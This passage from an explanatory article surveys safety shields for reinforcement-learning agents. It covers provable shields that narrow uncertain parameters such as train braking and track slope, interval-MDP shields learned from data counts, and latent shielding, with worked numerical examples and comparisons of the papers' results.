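The first three terms give the train's position after a full cycle of acceleration, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. A train that starts with enough room to stop therefore always keeps enough room. The proof is by induction, like the one for the safe gap between cars, and engineers can check it with KeYmaera X.

This rule is a formula rather than a table of states, so it needs no grid. In the crossing model described earlier, stronger brakes no longer fitted the speed intervals, so the engineer had to change the grid or the time step. With the formula, the engineer only has to enter a new value for B.

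The actual braking rate may also differ from the commanded one. In another version of the example, a command u produces an acceleration of θ · u + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield has a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, so it knows that full braking slows the train by at least:

θ_low · B − φ_high

Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s and B is 1 m/s². If θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 m/s², and the train needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.05, the distance falls to 235 metres, compared with 200 metres for a train that responds perfectly to its commands.

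The engineer writes the proof once, with symbols in place of the bounds. It rests on an invariant, a condition that must stay true throughout the run. For the train, the invariant is that it has enough room to stop. The engineer has to prove four things:

1. Every state that satisfies the invariant is safe.
2. If the agent takes an allowed action, the invariant is still true at the end of the cycle.
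3. The shield always has at least one action to allow.
4. Tighter bounds never make the invariant false in a state where it was true.

Without the fourth condition, new information about the train's brakes could lead the shield to classify the train's current state as unsafe. Software can automatically determine whether all four conditions hold if the unknowns are plain numbers and the equations of motion have polynomial solutions. Otherwise, a person may have to guide the proof.

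### Narrowing the bounds while the train runs

Feng and colleagues also consider a track with an unknown, varying slope, which adds an acceleration f(x) at position x. The engineer supplies a maximum for f and a limit k on how much f can change per metre. A sensor measures f with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ.

A measurement from a previous position says something about the current one, because f can have changed by at most k times the distance between them. Averaging n independent measurements ωᵢ, taken at positions xᵢ, gives an upper bound that fails with a probability of at most ε:

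f(x) ≤ average of (ωᵢ + k · |x − xᵢ|) + σ · z / √n

Here z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error exceeds with probability ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6. Suppose σ is 0.1 m/s², k is 0.001 m/s² per metre, and the train takes one measurement per metre. The table shows how much the shield must add to the average measurement.

| Latest measurements used | For noise | For distance | Total |
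|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 m/s² | 0 | 0.56 m/s² |
| 25 | 0.11 m/s² | 0.01 m/s² | 0.12 m/s² |
| 100 | 0.06 m/s² | 0.05 m/s² | 0.11 m/s² |
| 400 | 0.03 m/s² | 0.20 m/s² | 0.23 m/s² |

The best number of measurements depends on the track and the sensor, so Feng and colleagues let the agent learn how many to use. Their proof covers any choice the agent makes, as long as it chooses without seeing the measured values and never reuses a measurement in a later cycle. These rules prevent cherry-picking. An agent that took 100 readings at one spot and kept only the lowest would end up about 0.25 m/s² below the true value on average.

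Each new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total chance of failure that the engineer accepts. A budget of 10⁻⁶ allows 100 bounds with ε = 10⁻⁸. Once the budget is used up, the shield can use only what it has already learned.

The chance of a violation never exceeds the initial budget, however long the train runs, because every allowed action is safe unless a bound is wrong. The probabilistic shields in the previous section can let risk build up because they allow the agent to take small risks repeatedly.

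### What the reusable proof assumes

The guarantee applies only if the real system follows the equations for some fixed values of the unknowns, the sensor noise follows the stated distribution, and the initial state and bounds are correct.

Measurements may not reveal that the equations have the wrong form. Suppose the agent has only braked gently, and the wheels slip under full braking. The measurements will support a high θ, but in an emergency the train will stop later than the shield predicts. A failure chance of 10⁻⁸ also depends on the extreme tail of the normal distribution, which engineers can hardly test.

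Feng and colleagues trained agents on four tasks in environments that met their conditions. One train repeatedly carried goods over the same hill, and another had to cope with a different track in each episode. A robot with a lamp had to find a bridge at night without falling into the river. An aircraft had to avoid another aircraft, which either followed the collision-avoidance rules or might do anything. The table shows the average reward after training and average number of crashes during training. The second train appears twice because Feng and colleagues tested it under two sets of conditions.

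| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield that learns | Reward, shield with fixed bounds | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks and accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, smooth tracks and noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot at the river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

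Neither shield allowed any crashes. Narrowing the bounds recovered between about half and nearly all of the reward lost with fixed bounds. The robot could not learn its task with fixed bounds because it never located the bridge.

The gain in reward is more informative than the absence of crashes, which follows from the theorem in environments that meet its conditions. The gain suggests that, at least in these tasks, not knowing a few numbers accounts for much of the reward lost by using a conservative model.

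The engineer still has to write the equations, choose what to leave unspecified, set the initial bounds, find an invariant and complete the proof. Feng and colleagues say that shields for realistic families of models typically require insight into the application. Their method replaces repeated tuning with one harder task, which requires someone who can use a proof assistant.

### From counts to intervals

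When nobody can write down a system's equations, software can build a shield by counting what the system does. Three recent papers take this approach with different sources of data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses a fixed set of recordings. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses the experience an agent gains during training.

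If an action led to a certain next state in 50 of 1,000 trials, the best estimate of that transition's probability is 5%. The true value may be higher or lower, so the software puts an interval around the estimate. An MDP with an interval for each transition probability is called an interval MDP.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that works for any probability. After N independent trials, the true value lies within η of the observed share, except with a probability of at most δ, where:

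η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

For δ = 0.0001 and 1,000 trials, η is about 0.07. If the model has 1,000 uncertain transitions, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most 1,000 × 0.0001, or 10%.

The shield then assumes the most harmful probabilities that fit the intervals. The recursion from the previous section gains one more step:

x_h(s) = the minimum over all actions a of the maximum over all P within the intervals of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x_{h−1}(s′)

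The probabilities for each action must still add up to one. Suppose the drone from the six-cell map has tried every action equally often, and a gust occurred in 5% of each action's trials. The table shows the worst-case risk of a crash if the drone turns south at 1B, with δ = 0.0001.

| Trials of each action | Half-width η | Highest gust probability | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 27% | 7.4% |
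| 1,000 | 0.07 | 12% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 5.2% | 0.26% |

The true risk is 0.24%. With a threshold of 3%, the shield would block the turn after 100 trials and allow it after 1,000.

The computation also determines whether a high or low gust probability is the cautious choice. For the turn south at 1B, it uses the lowest probability in the interval, because a gust there would carry the drone to safety in 2B. In 1A and 2A, it uses the highest. With single probabilities, the engineer would have to make this choice separately for every state.

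Estimating the probabilities of rare events takes far more data. An interval with a half-width of 0.0001 requires about 500 million trials at the same δ. At one trial every half second, collecting them would take almost eight years for a single action.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more trials than necessary for rare events because its confidence interval has the same width whether the observed share is 0% or 50%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, whose width depends on that share. If an event never happens in about 99,000 trials, this interval puts an upper bound of 0.0001 on its probability. Those trials would take 14 hours, which is feasible for one action on a test bench but not for every action in thousands of states.

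### Who lists the possible transitions

As with conformance tests, no number of trials can show that a transition is impossible. Even if the wind never blows the drone from the northern row into the building in 1,000 trials, the Clopper-Pearson interval still includes a probability of 1%. A 1% risk per step becomes a 63% risk over 100 steps. A shield that guarded against every such possibility would hardly let the drone fly.

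All three papers therefore need additional information about which transitions exist. Galesloot and colleagues say their method relies only on the dataset and on knowledge of which states are safe, but they also assume that the list of possible transitions is known. Brorholt and colleagues require this list too. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues test one version with the list and one without.

The version without the list requires a known minimum probability instead. Suppose the engineer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%. Once the lower bounds for the observed transitions add up to more than 99%, less than 1% remains, which is too little for another transition. For the drone, with 95% calm air and 5% gusts, this takes about 29,000 trials of each action at δ = 0.0001.

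This assumption is just as hard to justify as the list. It is another cut-off for rare events, because it would rule out a motor failure with a probability of one in a thousand. A lower minimum probability would cover more failures but require more trials.

| | Galesloot and colleagues | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Brorholt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Fixed recordings | Simulator | The agent's own training |
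| Intervals | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson | By default, a method with no guarantee for finite data |
| Confidence that the intervals are right | 90% | 95% | None by default |
| What the shield limits | Risk after each action | Total risk of a run | Risk after each action, over 100 steps |
| List of possible transitions | Required | Required, or a minimum probability | Required |

An engineer who has a list of each action's possible outcomes can compute a worst-case shield before collecting any data. Learning the probabilities of those outcomes only lets the agent take small risks that this shield would block, which matters most when the winning region is small or empty.

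### What the learned shields achieved

Galesloot and colleagues study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recordings. Existing methods look for a policy that is probably not much worse than the one that produced the recordings. Where data are scarce, one of these methods copies the old policy, even if it was dangerous. Their shield removes risky actions from the old policy and the new one.

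In three of the four test problems, the shield allowed an action if its worst-case risk of failure was below 20%, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. In the fourth, a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the limit was 1%. The theorem guarantees with 90% confidence that every allowed action also meets the limit under the true probabilities. It assumes that an allowed action always exists, and it does not limit the total risk of a run.

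Each experiment ran 1,000 times. With small datasets, the shielded methods generally earned more reward than the unshielded ones. In Pac-Man, even the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than the average unshielded run. In another test, the agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. With little data, the shielded agent avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

In some tests, the old policy with a shield became worse as the dataset grew. The extra data narrowed the intervals, which lowered the calculated risks, so more actions passed the same fixed limit. The wider intervals had served as a hidden safety margin, so an engineer may need to lower the limit as data accumulate.

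Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a stronger guarantee. They extend the risk budget from the previous section to intervals, so that the average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget for any probabilities within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the total risk of a run stays within the initial budget. The shield also allows almost every policy that is safe for all probabilities within the intervals.

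The tests covered two versions each of a data-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The method's shields met the required level of safety in these tests. Shields built as if the estimated probabilities were exact often fell short of that level with small and medium samples, although they often allowed high rewards. With too few samples, the cautious method could not produce a shield for a version of Pac-Man in which the player sometimes slips. As the samples grew, the rewards with the cautious shields approached those with a shield built from the true probabilities.

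Each safety evaluation used only 15 episodes. Even with no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate would be 18%. The guarantee therefore depends on the proof, because a single evaluation could not confirm the 5% limit used in the standard version of Pac-Man.

Unlike the risk within a run, the remaining 5% chance that the intervals are wrong does not recur on every trip, because a given shield's intervals are either correct or not. But if a manufacturer installs the same shield in 1,000 vehicles, a wrong interval affects all of them.

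### Collecting data before there is a shield

Learning how dangerous an action is requires trying it. This is harmless in a simulator, but the resulting intervals describe the simulator rather than the real environment. If the simulator leaves out gusts, even a million trials won't show their effect. Collecting the same data on a real machine would take a long time. The grid world with bombs has 225 states and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each state-action pair requires 22.5 million steps. At two steps a second, a robot would need 130 days, even if it never had to travel back to a state for more samples.

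Using recordings of an existing controller avoids new risks, but a careful controller seldom does anything dangerous, so the intervals for dangerous actions stay wide and the shield keeps blocking them. This is safe but doesn't make the shield less conservative. Galesloot and colleagues had more varied data because the policies that produced their recordings chose at least half of their actions at random, which few operators would allow in a real car.

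Brorholt and colleagues collect data while training the agent. The agent counts the transitions it experiences, and after every 1,000 episodes the software updates the intervals and computes a new shield. The shield allows actions with a risk of up to 5% over the next 100 steps. If no action meets that limit, it allows the safest action and any others whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

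At first, the intervals are so wide that nearly every action looks unsafe. The shield cannot distinguish a known risky action from one the agent has rarely tried. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that would show which of the rarely tried actions are safe.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose any action at random. An episode of 100 steps has a 99.4% chance of including at least one unprotected step. When they restricted the random steps to allowed actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. In two of the five environments, the agent then missed better routes.

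They repeated each configuration 100 times. In one environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not fall in. The final policies compare as follows:

| Shield | Reward | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| Learned during training | 8.3 | 3.9% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |

The learned shield prevented nearly all the crashes, but its agent received less than half as much reward as one whose shield used the true probabilities. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policy with the learned shield still had violations in 8.3% of episodes, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the safest available actions. The agent had also found an imperfect route early on and tried it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. The shield then kept the agent on this route, although an untried one might have been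 safer.

The default intervals are also much narrower than Hoeffding's. The method starts with a wide interval that has the weight of 5 to 10 imaginary trials, so real trials soon outweigh it. If the starting interval runs from almost 0 to almost 1, the upper end after 50 gusts in 1,000 trials is 5.9%, compared with 12% for Hoeffding's inequality. But if the true probability is 5%, the upper end would fall below 5% in about 8% of samples of 1,000 trials. Brorholt and colleagues also tried Hoeffding's intervals, but these sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

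When the list of transitions is available and the winning region is not empty, a more cautious approach is to start with the worst-case shield and collect data while it is active. The drone could fly along the northern row and count gusts without risk. These counts would not help estimate gusts in the southern row unless the engineer assumed that the wind was the same everywhere. Under that assumption, every trial would help estimate a single number, much as measurements from one stretch of track help estimate the slope further on in Feng's train example. The assumption may fail in a street with tall buildings, where the wind can differ a great deal from one corner to the next.

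### Learning continuous motion

Counting transitions requires a finite list of states. For continuous motion, researchers often use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state from similar states in the data, with an error margin that grows with distance from the recorded states. In 2024, Reed and Lahijanian used deep kernel learning, in which a neural network helps determine which states count as similar, and turned the predictions into an interval MDP.

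These methods need less data because they generalise from one state to another, but they rely on an assumption about how smoothly the motion changes. Suppose a car has driven on dry road on both sides of a short icy patch but never on the patch itself. A Gaussian process that assumes smooth changes may predict good braking there with high confidence. Using Hoeffding's inequality avoids this error because it gives bounds only for states the car has visited. Feng and colleagues object that guarantees based on Gaussian processes depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

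A shield can also use a model learned from camera images. A neural network compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns to predict the next state. The shield uses the network to simulate many possible futures and blocks an action if too many end in a violation. Galesloot and colleagues trace this idea, latent shielding, to a 2022 paper by He and colleagues.

Latent shielding doesn't require the engineer to supply state variables, a grid or a list of transitions, but it largely loses the safety guarantee. Simulating more futures gives a more precise estimate of what the network predicts, but doesn't show how close those predictions are to reality. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields of this kind generally have no guarantee that holds for a finite amount of data.

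### When the environment changes

All the intervals based on counts assume that the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the drone has recorded 10,000 trials of an action in summer, with gusts in 5% of them. In autumn the true figure rises to 20%. After another 1,000 trials, the combined data contain 700 gusts in 11,000 trials, or 6.4%. With δ = 0.0001, Hoeffding's interval runs from 4.2% to 8.5%. The shield then uses a range far below the true figure because most of the data come from summer.

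If the software used only the latest 1,000 trials, the interval would run from about 13% to 27% and contain the true value. But it would never become narrower than that, so the shield would stay more conservative even in years when the wind did not change. The engineer has to decide how soon to discard old data, based on how quickly the environment can change. Brorholt and colleagues assume a static environment, so they do not have to make this choice.

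Feng and colleagues allow the unknown quantities to change between episodes but not within one. At the start of each episode, the shield discards what it has learned, returns to its initial bounds and receives a new safety budget. The budgets add up, so with a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode, the chance of a violation in 10,000 episodes is at most 0.001.

For the train with uncertain brakes, this means starting every trip with a stopping distance of 400 metres and reducing it towards 235 as measurements come in. If the brakes have worn since the last trip, the new measurements will reflect the wear. But if they overheat on a long descent, the bounds from the start of the trip may already be wrong, and the shield will let the train accelerate when it no longer has room to stop.
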